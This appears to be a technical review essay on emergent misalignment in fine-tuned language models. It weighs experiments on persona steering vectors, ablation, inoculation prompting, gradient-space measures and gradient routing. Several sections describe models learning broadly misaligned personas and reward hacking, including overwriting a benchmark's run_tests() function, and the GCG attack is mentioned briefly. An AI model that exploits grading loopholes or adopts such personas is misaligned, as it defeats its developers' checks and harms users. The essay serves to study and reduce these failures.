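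Most experiments used the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct version. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned these models on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code or on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. They used LoRA in some runs and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, in others. They then asked the models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, usually collecting 800 answers per condition, and reported misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

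Fine-tuning on insecure code caused little misalignment. The instruct model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the rate fell as adapter rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and it never rose much above 2% in the 7B and 14B models. Bad medical advice raised the rate to about 22% even with full fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this as a shortcut. A small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses a persona that already makes such code more likely. To test this, they measured how the loss changed as they steered the instruct model slightly towards the persona before any fine-tuning. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about 0 for a random direction. It was also −0.37 on secure code, so about 70% of the benefit appears with harmless code too.

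### Adding the direction to another model

The persona direction is the difference between the means of a model's misaligned and aligned answers, taken in a band of late layers. Computing it requires a model that already misbehaves, and there were only 38 to 177 misaligned answers, depending on the training data.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the direction can cause misalignment by adding it to models without the harmful training. Steering the misaligned model itself would be a poor test, since that training has already changed it in many other ways. In one experiment, they took the direction from the misaligned instruct model and added it to the original base model. In another, they took it from the misaligned base model and added it to a model trained on secure code. The table gives the number of misaligned answers out of 2,000.

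| Direction added | Original base model | Model trained on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 71 (3.55%) | 67 (3.35%) |
| Random, same length | 18 (0.90%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| None | 11 (0.55%) | 3 (0.15%) |

They give a different reason for using a second model, saying that the base model contains the persona but can't express it coherently when steered. Their own results fit poorly with this explanation. The 3.55% comes from steering the base model, and 94% of its answers under steering were still prose. In a later test with recalibrated strengths, the base model again became misaligned, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. The transplant therefore shows that the direction can cause misalignment in some models, but it is weaker evidence about the chat models people use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had more success with chat models, since most of their vectors from early pretraining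 could steer a finished one.

The gap between 71 and 18 answers is too large to be sampling noise. Drake and Eberstadt also tried a sentiment direction of the same length as a control, and it produced 3 misaligned answers out of 800 (0.38%). So the effect requires more than a direction that encodes something about text. The misaligned answers were also spread over all eight questions, so the direction probably doesn't encode the topic of one or two questions that often drew such answers.

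Drake and Eberstadt repeated the transplant with directions from three more training runs, using 800 answers for each. The misalignment rate averaged 2.83 ± 0.26%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Sampling error alone would give each run's rate a standard error of about 0.59 percentage points, so the close agreement between runs is partly luck. They left out a fourth run, which yielded only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so the average covers only runs with enough misaligned answers to compute a direction.

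As they increased the steering strength, misalignment rose and then coherence collapsed. They ran the large experiment at a strength from the range where the persona direction worked, which gave it an advantage over the random directions. Searching for a suitable strength for each random direction would remove this advantage, but seems unlikely to close a fourfold gap.

The appendix lists the number of training runs and answers for each result, but not the number of random directions. If each run used only one, four runs can show that the persona direction beats a typical random direction by a wide margin, but not how often a random direction would do as well.

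### Ablating it from a misaligned model

Drake and Eberstadt ran the ablation on the 32B instruct model after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, because they needed a model with plenty of misalignment to remove. Ablating the model's own persona direction in the most effective band of layers lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left it at about 22%. Each condition had 800 answers, all from one training run.

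The paper's text describes the random control as matched on coherence, while a figure describes it as matched on norm. Neither match makes it a strong control. Matching norms makes no difference because the effect of ablating a direction doesn't depend on its length. Ablating a random direction removes almost nothing from the activations, so it should leave coherence unchanged. If ablating the persona direction also leaves coherence unchanged, the two conditions will match on coherence even though the random ablation does almost nothing.

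Matching on coherence does show that the model did not score better merely by writing nonsense. Ablating the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate further, to 3.1%, but also reduced coherence somewhat, so part of that fall may not reflect better behaviour.

As a better control, Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction of a model trained on insecure code from the medical model, and this did not reduce misalignment. Like the medical direction, it comes from a contrast between misaligned and aligned answers, so the reduction from ablating the medical direction must depend on something more specific than removing a direction of that kind. The result fits Li, Dai and colleagues' failed transfer from insecure code to medical advice in Olmo.

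### Steering away during training

Subtracting a misalignment direction while a trained model answers should make it less misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt instead subtracted the direction during training, while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice.

| Steering during training | Misaligned afterwards, first run | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 21.8–26.8% |
| Away from the persona, strength 2 | 37.8% | – |
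| Away from the persona, strength 4 | 51.2% | 48.0–51.2% |
| Random direction, same length | 15.5% | 15.5–19.4% |

Nadaf cites the rise to 51% as a single-seed result, which was true of an earlier version of the paper. The current version uses three training seeds, each with a new random direction and 800 answers per condition. Misalignment rose by 23 to 27 percentage points in every run. Three random directions are too few for a small p-value, but the lowest rate with the persona direction was 28.6 points above the highest rate with a random one, and the rates with random directions differed by only 3.9 points. Incoherent answers can't explain the increase, because they lower the rate.

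All three random runs ended with less misalignment than all three unsteered runs, so a constant disturbance during training seems to reduce how much misalignment the model learns. In the first run, the persona direction was 36 points worse than the random direction and 27 points worse than no steering. The comparison with no steering is the relevant one for deciding whether to steer at all.

The proposed explanation is that training compensates for the steering. This is the reverse of preventative steering, and the same toy model applies. The weights' own component a starts at 1, steering adds ε, and the model fits the training answers best when a + ε is 4.

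| During training | Total at the start | First push on a | Value of a after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| Steering away, ε = −2 | −1 | +5 | 6 |
| Steering away, ε = −4 | −3 | +7 | 8 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Steering away from the persona makes the training answers harder to predict, so training pushes the weights further towards the persona until they cancel the added vector. When the vector is removed, the extra shift towards the persona remains, in proportion to the steering strength. The measured misalignment rates fit this pattern surprisingly well, rising by 13.8 points from no steering to strength 2 and by another 13.4 from strength 2 to 4. However, a misalignment rate need not rise in proportion to a component of the activations, and only one run included strength 2.

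The account also explains why random directions did not have this effect. The weights can cancel a random vector too, but the resulting excess points in a direction mostly unrelated to misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt report that steering towards the persona while training on insecure code produced no more misalignment than steering towards a random direction. They conclude that misalignment depends on the structure of the weight update and can't be produced by steering along one direction. But if training compensates for the steering, steering towards the persona should leave less of it in the weights, so there was no reason to expect misalignment. The experiment also couldn't detect a reduction, because full fine-tuning on insecure code produces almost no misalignment even without steering. Steering towards the persona during training on medical advice would be more informative, since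 compensation should bring the rate below 24%.

Another possible explanation is that the model may simply learn more from the harmful data. Steering away from the persona probably increases the loss on harmful answers more than a random vector of the same length does, and a larger loss can produce larger updates in every direction. Matching the two vectors on loss, as in Grant and colleagues' comparison, would help here too. One could also ablate the persona direction from the finished model. If the extra misalignment comes from an excess along that direction, ablation should remove most of it.

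The available loss measurements don't show whether the persona direction was important. After the 7B model's medical training, the slope of the loss along the direction was only 0.013, but a small slope is compatible with an important direction. In the toy model, the slope is exactly zero after training however much the direction matters, because training stops when the loss can't fall any further. The pressure to compensate is determined by how quickly the loss rises under a large push along the direction.

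The same difficulty affects a method that Drake and Eberstadt propose for predicting misalignment. After full fine-tuning of the 32B models, the size of the slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme-sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates rose in the same order, from 0.1% to 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. Four values would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and each dataset had only one training run. Drake and Eberstadt call the method tentative. It may also partly measure how far each run was from finishing.

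### Why ablation during training behaves differently

Ablating a direction throughout training has a different effect from steering away from it more strongly, as the last row of the toy table shows. Ablation sets the total to zero whatever the weights produce, so changing a has no effect on the loss, and training does not increase a. The loss stays high, so the model has to fit the answers in some other way.

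Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction in the late layers while training the 32B instruct model on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, then tested the model without the ablation. Ablating this single direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. A related method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, had already reduced misalignment from insecure code by removing several directions during training.

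These rates correspond to about 38, 13 and 35 misaligned answers out of 800. The difference between 13 and 35 is larger than expected from sampling answers alone, but each condition had only one training run, and runs can differ greatly. The run that Drake and Eberstadt left out of the transplant experiment gave one misaligned answer in 251 without any protection, so a single run at 1.6% could be low by chance. As with ablation after training, ablating the random direction removes almost nothing, so that condition is close to a second run of ordinary training.

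The ablated model still learned some of the narrow task. Among its coherent code answers, 8.0% were insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Ordinary LoRA training gives 27.8% elsewhere in the paper, but that figure probably comes from a different test, in which case only the random control is a safe comparison. If the tests were the same, even random ablation would have cut the rate of insecure code by more than half, which would be strange for an intervention that hardly changes the activations.

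Drake and Eberstadt conclude from the contrast with the medical runs that removing the persona direction works when the data is covertly harmful, like insecure code, and can backfire when the data is openly harmful, like bad medical advice. Nadaf argues instead that the operation matters, because ablation sets the component to zero while steering away drives it to a large negative value. He cites as evidence that misalignment fell when Drake and Eberstadt also ablated the direction in the medical setting. But they did that after training, when the weights could no longer change to compensate.

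| | Steering away during training | Ablation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | not tested | misalignment fell (32B, LoRA) |
| Bad medical advice | misalignment rose (7B, full fine-tuning) | not tested |

The two tested cases differ in data, operation, model size and fine-tuning method, so the experiments can't show which difference matters. The toy model favours Nadaf's explanation. Ablating the direction throughout the 7B medical training would be a fair test of that explanation, because it should work if Nadaf is right, while Drake and Eberstadt's rule doesn't guarantee that it would.

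Even if Nadaf is right about compensation, a model can learn a trait through other directions. He notes that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during training, the penalty failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions. This may be why some misalignment remained after Drake and Eberstadt's ablation.

### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can do something similar to preventative steering without access to activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a short system prompt asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed it at test time. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

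In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences. The explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. If the prompt already makes bad answers less surprising, there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

Tan and colleagues used a placebo prompt as the control instead of a random direction, because their method adds nothing to the activations. One effective prompt described the model's code as often containing a subtle error. The placebo had nearly the same wording but mentioned only that users often ask for code, and it did not prevent misalignment. A meaningless trigger string also failed. The protection therefore depends on describing the behaviour, not just on training with an unusual prompt that is absent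 at test time.

Drake and Eberstadt used an inoculation prompt that presents the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise requested by the user. With LoRA fine-tuning, this lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in the 32B instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. It also almost eliminated the activations' shift towards the persona, which suggests that inoculation and ablation act partly on the same mechanism. They trained once per condition and compared inoculation with ordinary training, not with a placebo prompt.

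The side effects were mixed. The share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, and the share of that code that was insecure fell from 27.8% to 9.7%. The second change is welcome for insecure code, but losing about two thirds of a skill that someone wanted the model to learn would be a serious drawback. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour, so the loss may depend on the prompt. Drake and Eberstadt's framing covers the code itself, while "malicious, evil assistant" describes only the broader character.

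A prompt is harder to calibrate than a steering coefficient. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that the inoculation prompts in its emergent-misalignment experiments often failed to elicit the trait from the untrained model, possibly because the model refused. It also cites earlier work that linked stronger elicitation to better protection. A prompt can also be too strong. In one case from a second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training data contained, and training then reduced the trait. The same thing happens in the toy model of preventative steering when the added vector is too large.

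Inoculated models may also still be capable of the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues could elicit broad misalignment from them with certain system prompts, including "You write insecure code", which they had not used in training and doesn't ask for general misbehaviour. A rate of 0.0% on eight questions under an ordinary prompt doesn't rule this out.

### One persona or several

If every harmful dataset strengthened the same persona, the directions extracted from different models should be nearly parallel. However, ordinary cosine similarity can overstate how closely they align. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes how a transformer's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar activations. Two directions extracted from such activations can look alike because both follow the few directions in which all activations vary most.

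Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space until activations vary equally in every direction. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) defines it as multiplying each activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine between two directions p and q after whitening is

cos_w(p, q) = pᵀΣ⁻¹q / √(pᵀΣ⁻¹p × qᵀΣ⁻¹q)

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. The similarity before whitening came entirely from the first coordinate, where activations vary more.

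Drake and Eberstadt found a milder version of this. The persona directions from the base and instruct models had an ordinary cosine of about 0.80, which fell to 0.31 after whitening. They also compared directions from different training datasets. The whitened cosine was 0.27 between the insecure code and medical advice directions, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. For one of those five, financial and extreme-sports advice, whitening lowered the cosine from 0.57 to 0.04.

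Noise in the directions can't explain such low values. Directions computed from two halves of the same data had a whitened cosine of about 0.98, and directions from different training runs on the same data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. The 0.75 to 0.84 range is the fairest comparison, since even a single shared persona would not produce a cosine of 1 across separate training runs. By that standard, 0.27 is a partial overlap and 0.04 is hardly any.

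Code and medical advice overlap most, which is odd. Li, Dai and colleagues found almost no similarity between that pair in Olmo, but a strong similarity between medical and financial advice. They used a different model and ordinary cosines, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but together they show that the ranking of persona similarities can depend on the similarity measure. Despite the overlap between code and medical advice, ablating the code direction did not help the medical model.

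The word "causal" in Drake and Eberstadt's "whitened/causal metric" could mislead, because the metric measures angles between directions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains the causal inner product as a rescaling based on the covariance of the model's output vectors, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently come out roughly orthogonal. Only interventions such as the transplant and the ablation can show whether two directions have the same effect on behaviour. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, a medical direction suppressed misalignment from extreme-sports advice.

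### One model family and low rates

All four interventions used Qwen2.5, and other models respond differently to the same training. Drake and Eberstadt also fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code. It wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control (21% vs. 10%), but its broad misalignment rate was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Full fine-tuning on insecure code does make GPT-4o misaligned, but it had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment across training seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. A persona direction can't be tested in this way in a model that never becomes misaligned.

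The low rates make the results on insecure code and the transplant sensitive to small errors. In the three repeated transplants, the persona and random directions differed by about 14 answers in every 800, or about 1.8%. Drake and Eberstadt's judge, a Qwen3 model, disagreed with GPT-4o about misalignment on a larger share, 2.2% of 678 validation answers. Errors that affect every condition equally would cancel out, but a judge might be more likely to misread the unusual answers that steering produces. The differences in the medical experiments are much larger, at 12 to 27 points, so the effects of the ablation after training and the reversal are measured more reliably than the effect of the transplant.

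## Misalignment directions in gradient space

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so Nadaf looked for misalignment there as well as in the activations. He measured whether the first training step on a dataset moves Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers. He then tried removing his persona subspace, the small set of directions he had extracted by contrasting reckless and cautious descriptions of a speaker, from the weight updates.

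### The margin and the first training step

For a question q with a misaligned answer a⁺ and an aligned answer a⁻, Nadaf's margin is

M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)

He collected 195 pairs of answers for 75 prompts. Both answers in a pair come from the same three misaligned models, so the margin doesn't simply compare a fine-tuned model's style with the original's. Their lengths differ by at most 96 tokens, which matters because a longer answer usually has a lower total log-probability. Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the model gave the aligned answers a much higher probability on average, although it gave the misaligned answer a higher probability in a few pairs.

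The gradient ∇M points in the direction that raises the margin fastest. Nadaf compares it with the first step that Adam, the usual optimiser, would take on a dataset. Adam divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. On the first step, the only available estimate is the size of that same gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount, either up or down. If L is the loss on the dataset, the direction of the step is

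u = −sign(∇L)

and the inner product ∇M · u is the rate at which the margin rises along it.

Suppose a model has only two weights and ∇M = (4, −3), which has length 5.

| Dataset | Loss gradient ∇L | First step u | ∇M · u | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.5, −0.1) | (1, 1) | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.14 |
| B | (−0.2, 0.6) | (1, −1) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.99 |
| C | (0.3, −0.4) | (−1, 1) | −4 − 3 = −7 | −0.99 |

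Training on A or B raises the margin at first, while training on C lowers it. A and B push the first weight the same way, so the difference of 6 between them comes entirely from the second weight. For A, the gradient is much smaller on the second weight than on the first, but taking signs makes them count equally, so the second cancels most of the first's effect. An ordinary gradient step along (0.5, 0.1) would have had a cosine of 0.67.

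Nadaf's step covers roughly 14 billion weights, so it is the first step of full fine-tuning, but he then trained his models with LoRA. In LoRA, the matrix B normally starts at zero, so the first step changes only B and is much more restricted in how it can move the full weights. The measurement therefore only approximates how those training runs began.

### Why all real text beats a random direction

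Nadaf computed the step for each dataset from 64 examples. The table gives its average cosine with the margin gradient.

| First step computed from | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| The same code, requested for teaching | 0.0178 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code, with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0316 |
| The misaligned test answers themselves | 0.0721 |
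| Random signs | 0.0000029 |

The random figure is an average over the 195 answer pairs, and the others are averages over the 75 prompts. Which average is used makes little difference (harmless chat scores 0.0235 when averaged over pairs). Training on the misaligned test answers has to raise the margin, so that row only confirms that the measurement works.

The random control is a single vector of random signs, with the same length as the other steps. The cosines for the five datasets are about 6,000 to 11,000 times the control's, but these ratios mean little because another random draw could have given a negative average.

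The standard deviation of the cosine is a more useful baseline than the average. For random directions in P dimensions, it should be 1/√P. The measured value was 0.0000086, which corresponds to about 14 billion dimensions, roughly the size of the model. Applying the formula to the average of 0.0000029 instead would give about 120 billion, which is far too many. The datasets' cosines lie 2,000 to 3,700 standard deviations from zero. One random direction is enough for this comparison because practically every draw gives a tiny cosine in so many dimensions.

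The cosine is 0.0041 higher for harmless chat than for insecure code (95% interval 0.0010 to 0.0073), and it is higher still for mismatched requests and answers. A cosine above the random control is therefore not evidence of misalignment.

The margin itself has the same problem, since most of its rise evidently comes from fine-tuning in general. In another experiment, Nadaf compared training on harmful data from four domains with training on an equally large and varied set of harmless data. The harmful data raised the margin by 44 nats and the harmless data by 38, although the judge rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after training on the harmful data and only 1.0% after training on the harmless data.

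Nadaf leaves the cause open. Training on almost any unfamiliar text may make the model's predictions less sharply peaked, which helps the least likely answers most. Since the misaligned answers start out much less likely than the aligned ones, the gap between them would narrow. This would also fit the high cosine for mismatched answers, which are especially hard to predict. A placebo margin between pairs of harmless answers with an equally large initial gap could test this. If insecure code raised that margin as quickly, the common part of the cosines would be unrelated to harm.

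The total weight changes of three published misaligned models, trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037. These are a fifth to a seventh of the cosine for the first step on insecure code, and are also lower than the cosine for the first step on harmless chat. Because a gradient describes only small changes to the weights, a low cosine is no evidence that a full training run is safe.

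### The same code, requested for different reasons

A more informative comparison is between Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset and their version in which the user requests the same code for a security course. Subtracting one dataset's cosine from the other's on the same prompt removes whatever the two datasets have in common.

The cosine was 0.0014 higher for the version without the educational request (95% interval 0.0007 to 0.0021). In Nadaf's original units, the difference is 1.30 million nats per unit step (interval 0.71 to 1.88 million). These numbers are large because a unit step changes every weight by 1, far more than any real step would. The difference was positive for 52 of the 75 prompts, and none of 10,000 random sign reassignments produced a difference as large as the observed one.

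The effect is reliable but small, at about 7% of the level that both versions share. Cliff's δ, another measure of its size, was 0.075, so a randomly chosen reading for the insecure version exceeds a randomly chosen one for the educational version about 54% of the time. Pairing the readings makes this small effect detectable because the two sets have a correlation of 0.99.

The effect is also uneven across prompts. Of the 75 prompts, 32 are Betley and colleagues' eight questions or rewordings of them. The difference was positive for 28 of these 32, but for only 24 of the other 43. Nadaf's test appears to count the rewordings as separate prompts, so it probably overstates the evidence that the effect extends to questions in general.

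The educational request also changes the wording of the prompt, so the difference might not come from intent. In a related experiment, Nadaf added text to the prompts that made the bad code unsurprising, much like Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompts. This lowered the inner product by 1.64 million nats per unit step, while a scrambled placebo text of the same length lowered it by only 0.16 million, so most of the effect comes from the meaning of the added text. He did not train a model on the modified data to see whether it became less misaligned.

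He fine-tuned models on the insecure and educational versions, with three training seeds each. The first-step readings predicted which prompts' margins would rise most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But readings from one dataset predicted the results of training on the other nearly as well, so they mostly identify prompts whose margins move easily, whatever the training data.

The educational model gave more misaligned answers than the insecure model for every seed at both checkpoints, the reverse of the expected order. Each model gave 400 answers to the eight questions, and 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure models' answers were judged misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% of the educational models' answers. The intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of a reversal. Still, the only gradient comparison with a close control showed a difference that the trained models' behaviour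 did not confirm.

### Using gradients to sort training examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to single examples in *Follow the Gradient*. They asked whether insecure code has gradients similar to those of the harmful answers that models give after training on it. They used a Qwen coding model and Mistral-Small-24B, both fine-tuned on insecure code. They gave each model non-coding questions and kept the answers that another model judged clearly misaligned.

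Storing billions of gradient entries for every example would be impractical. Reddy and colleagues use only the last four transformer blocks and compress the gradient of each weight matrix to 32 × 32 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves inner products. They then approximate this small matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v. The similarity between examples i and j is

s(i, j) = Σ (uᵢ · uⱼ)(vᵢ · vⱼ)

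summed over the weight matrices. An example's score is its average similarity to the model's misaligned answers.

As a control, Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 would mean no separation. With this many examples, sampling error is about 0.005, which is too small to explain either result's distance from 0.5.

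Secure code is a much better control than random text, but the AUC of 0.604 has two other possible explanations. First, secure and insecure code differ in many ways, so an arbitrary direction in gradient space may also separate them to some extent. Scoring the examples against many random directions would show how often one produces an AUC that high. Second, the models had already trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and familiar examples may have gradients that resemble those of anything the model writes, harmful or not. Scoring the examples against the same model's harmless answers would distinguish the effect of familiarity from that of harm.

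Reddy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by He and colleagues that includes a comparison of this kind, with randomly chosen training data as the control and the model's behaviour as the outcome. He and colleagues ranked harmless training examples by their gradient similarity to harmful answers minus their similarity to safe refusals. As in Nadaf's paired comparison, the subtraction removes much of what all text has in common. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

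Reddy and colleagues applied their own score to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated attack on a model's safeguards, by up to 22%. Filtering with the score also worked better than filtering with a language-model judge or an earlier gradient method. These results support using the score as a filter, but it could work this well without representing misalignment specifically.

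### Taking the persona subspace out of the updates

If misalignment entered the weights along the persona subspace, blocking updates in that subspace should prevent it. Nadaf tested this while training on reckless financial advice. He put LoRA adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. The columns of B determine where an adapter can write, so at every step he removed the part of B's gradient inside the subspace:

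∇B ← (I − UUᵀ) ∇B

The columns of U span at most 12 of the 5,120 dimensions. The filter made almost no difference to misalignment, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it, across 1,400 answers and two training seeds per condition. The models also learned to give bad financial advice about equally well with and without the filter.

One likely reason is that a model can produce activity along a direction without any new weights that write there. Let z be the input to one of the two matrices, W its original weights and ΔW the trained change. The output's component along a persona direction v is

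v·(Wz) + v·(ΔWz)

The filter is meant to keep the second term at zero, but the first can still grow. Training the earlier layers changes their output z, and the original weights W can turn the new z into persona activity. Projecting v out of the activations removes both terms.

The filter may also have removed too little to have an effect. In the three published misaligned models, only about 0.3% of the weight change writes along the persona subspace.

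Adam can also reintroduce a component that the filter removed, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately. In two dimensions, if the forbidden direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (1, 0), filtering leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is orthogonal to the forbidden direction. But Adam's first step is then along (−1, 1), which has a component of 0.2 along the forbidden direction. To catch this, Nadaf logged how much of each update fell inside the subspace.

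He also tried the opposite filter, which keeps only the part of the gradient inside the persona subspace. Misalignment fell to 11.5%, even though training was confined to the directions that were supposed to carry it, and the share of on-topic answers with bad financial advice fell from 80.1% to 50.7%. The model probably learned less of everything because it had at most 12 output directions available. He reports no comparison with a random subspace of the same size. If training in random directions produced much less than 11.5% misalignment, the persona subspace would be unusually effective for learning misalignment.

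A further experiment included a random subspace for comparison. Nadaf blocked eight directions derived from the weight changes of the published misaligned models. These directions normally made up 17% of the update. Blocking them lowered the margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for eight random directions. Fine-tuning had raised the margin by about 45 nats, so the larger reduction undid only about 1% of the rise. Judged misalignment went from 22.6% to 20.9% in a single training run, and Nadaf did not have the random condition's answers judged. Training seems to produce the same behaviour through other directions even when the blocked ones are those it normally uses heavily.

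### Confining updates to trusted directions

Blocking a few directions leaves thousands of others open. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead allow only a few. They aim to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole in the grading instead of doing the task. Other researchers have tried to detect reward hacking with gradient vectors.

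They first train briefly on clean examples and find the main output directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where the columns of U are the top 1, 5 or 10 clean directions, and Λ gives more weight to the directions that changed most in the clean training.

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that make training smoother. The true reward measures performance with the loophole removed.

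| Training method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it did not do so in 400 steps, and with five or ten, it did so after about 200.

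The differences after two epochs are very large, but none of the three alternatives restricts training to a small subspace. That restriction may itself make the loophole harder to learn, because the model can hardly change. Nadaf's opposite filter, which kept only a few directions, reduced misalignment even when those were persona directions. The true rewards don't rule this explanation out, because all nine values for the restricted runs lie between 0.510 and 0.541, with no clear rise from one epoch to two.

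Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary and report no repeated runs or comparisons with random subspaces. Training in random subspaces of the same rank would test whether any restriction this tight delays the model's use of the loophole. Directions from brief training on unrelated text would be a stricter test, because they would share whatever updates from real text have in common but contain nothing specific to solving the problems honestly.

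## A reward-hacking vector, an unrelated placebo vector and a Haar-random control

Deng and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning a loophole by restricting how its weights could change. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the loophole, but in a part of the network that its developers delete before deployment. The talk *Gradient Routing* describes the general aim as confining what a network learns to regions chosen in advance. In 2026 wassname, an independent researcher who posts on LessWrong, tested whether a steering vector could decide which training updates go into the part to be deleted. The experiment was small, but it compared the extracted vector with a Haar-random direction and a placebo direction, and the two comparisons supported different conclusions.

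### Sending updates to an adapter that will be deleted

The model, Qwen3-4B, had two LoRA adapters on each weight matrix, one to keep and one to delete:

W′ = W + B_keep A_keep + B_del A_del

Both adapters are active during training. An answer that a classifier confidently labels a hack updates only the second adapter, and one it confidently labels honest updates only the first. Answers it is uncertain about are not tied to either adapter. Before deployment, the developers reset the second adapter to its initial state, which should remove what it learned.

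The method can work even if the classifier misses many hacks. Once the second adapter has learned to hack, it also contributes to answers that the classifier didn't flag, so training pushes the first adapter less towards hacking. This effect is called absorption, a term from the paper that introduced gradient routing. The type of reinforcement learning used here samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the second adapter already makes every answer in a group hack, they all earn the same reward, and the first adapter learns nothing from them.

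Earlier work found that routing still succeeds when 40–50% of the labels for the unwanted behaviour are missing. wassname infers that false alarms are probably more harmful, because if an honest solution is sent to the wrong adapter, the developers will delete that skill. The earlier experiments varied only the missing labels, so they did not test this.

Hacks that nobody has noticed yet are hard to label, so the plan was to replace the labels with a vector. This vector was the difference-of-means direction between cheating and clean solutions, taken from about 20 contrast pairs that each had one of both for a programming problem. An answer was classified as a hack if it scored high enough along this direction.

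### The first result

The training problems were LeetCode programming exercises from a public benchmark with a deliberate loophole. The benchmark grades each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which a model can overwrite by defining its own version. The prompt mentions the function's name but doesn't state that the model can overwrite it.

The model normally took more than 40 hours to learn the loophole on a single graphics card. To cut this to about 5 hours, wassname added 4 ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 answers for the first 30 steps. The table shows the share of hacked answers on problems the model had not trained on, measured after the second adapter was reset.

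| Direction used to flag answers | Hacking rate | Direction inside the adapter's subspace? |
|---|---|---|
| None (no routing) | 0.323 | – |
| Haar-random | 0.094 | no |
| Cheating minus clean solutions | 0.000 | yes |
| Vampires minus werewolves | 0.000 | yes |

The last row shows the placebo direction, extracted in the same way from text about vampires and werewolves. It eliminated hacking as completely as the reward-hacking vector.

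The hacking vector beat both the unrouted model and the random direction, but it only tied with the placebo, a vector about vampires that can't contain much information about cheating on programming tests. Without the placebo, the result would have looked like a success for the hacking vector. With one placebo that ties with the extracted vector, the Monte Carlo p-value is 1.

The random direction removed 71% of the hacking by itself, so most of the effect did not require a direction that represents cheating or any other concept.

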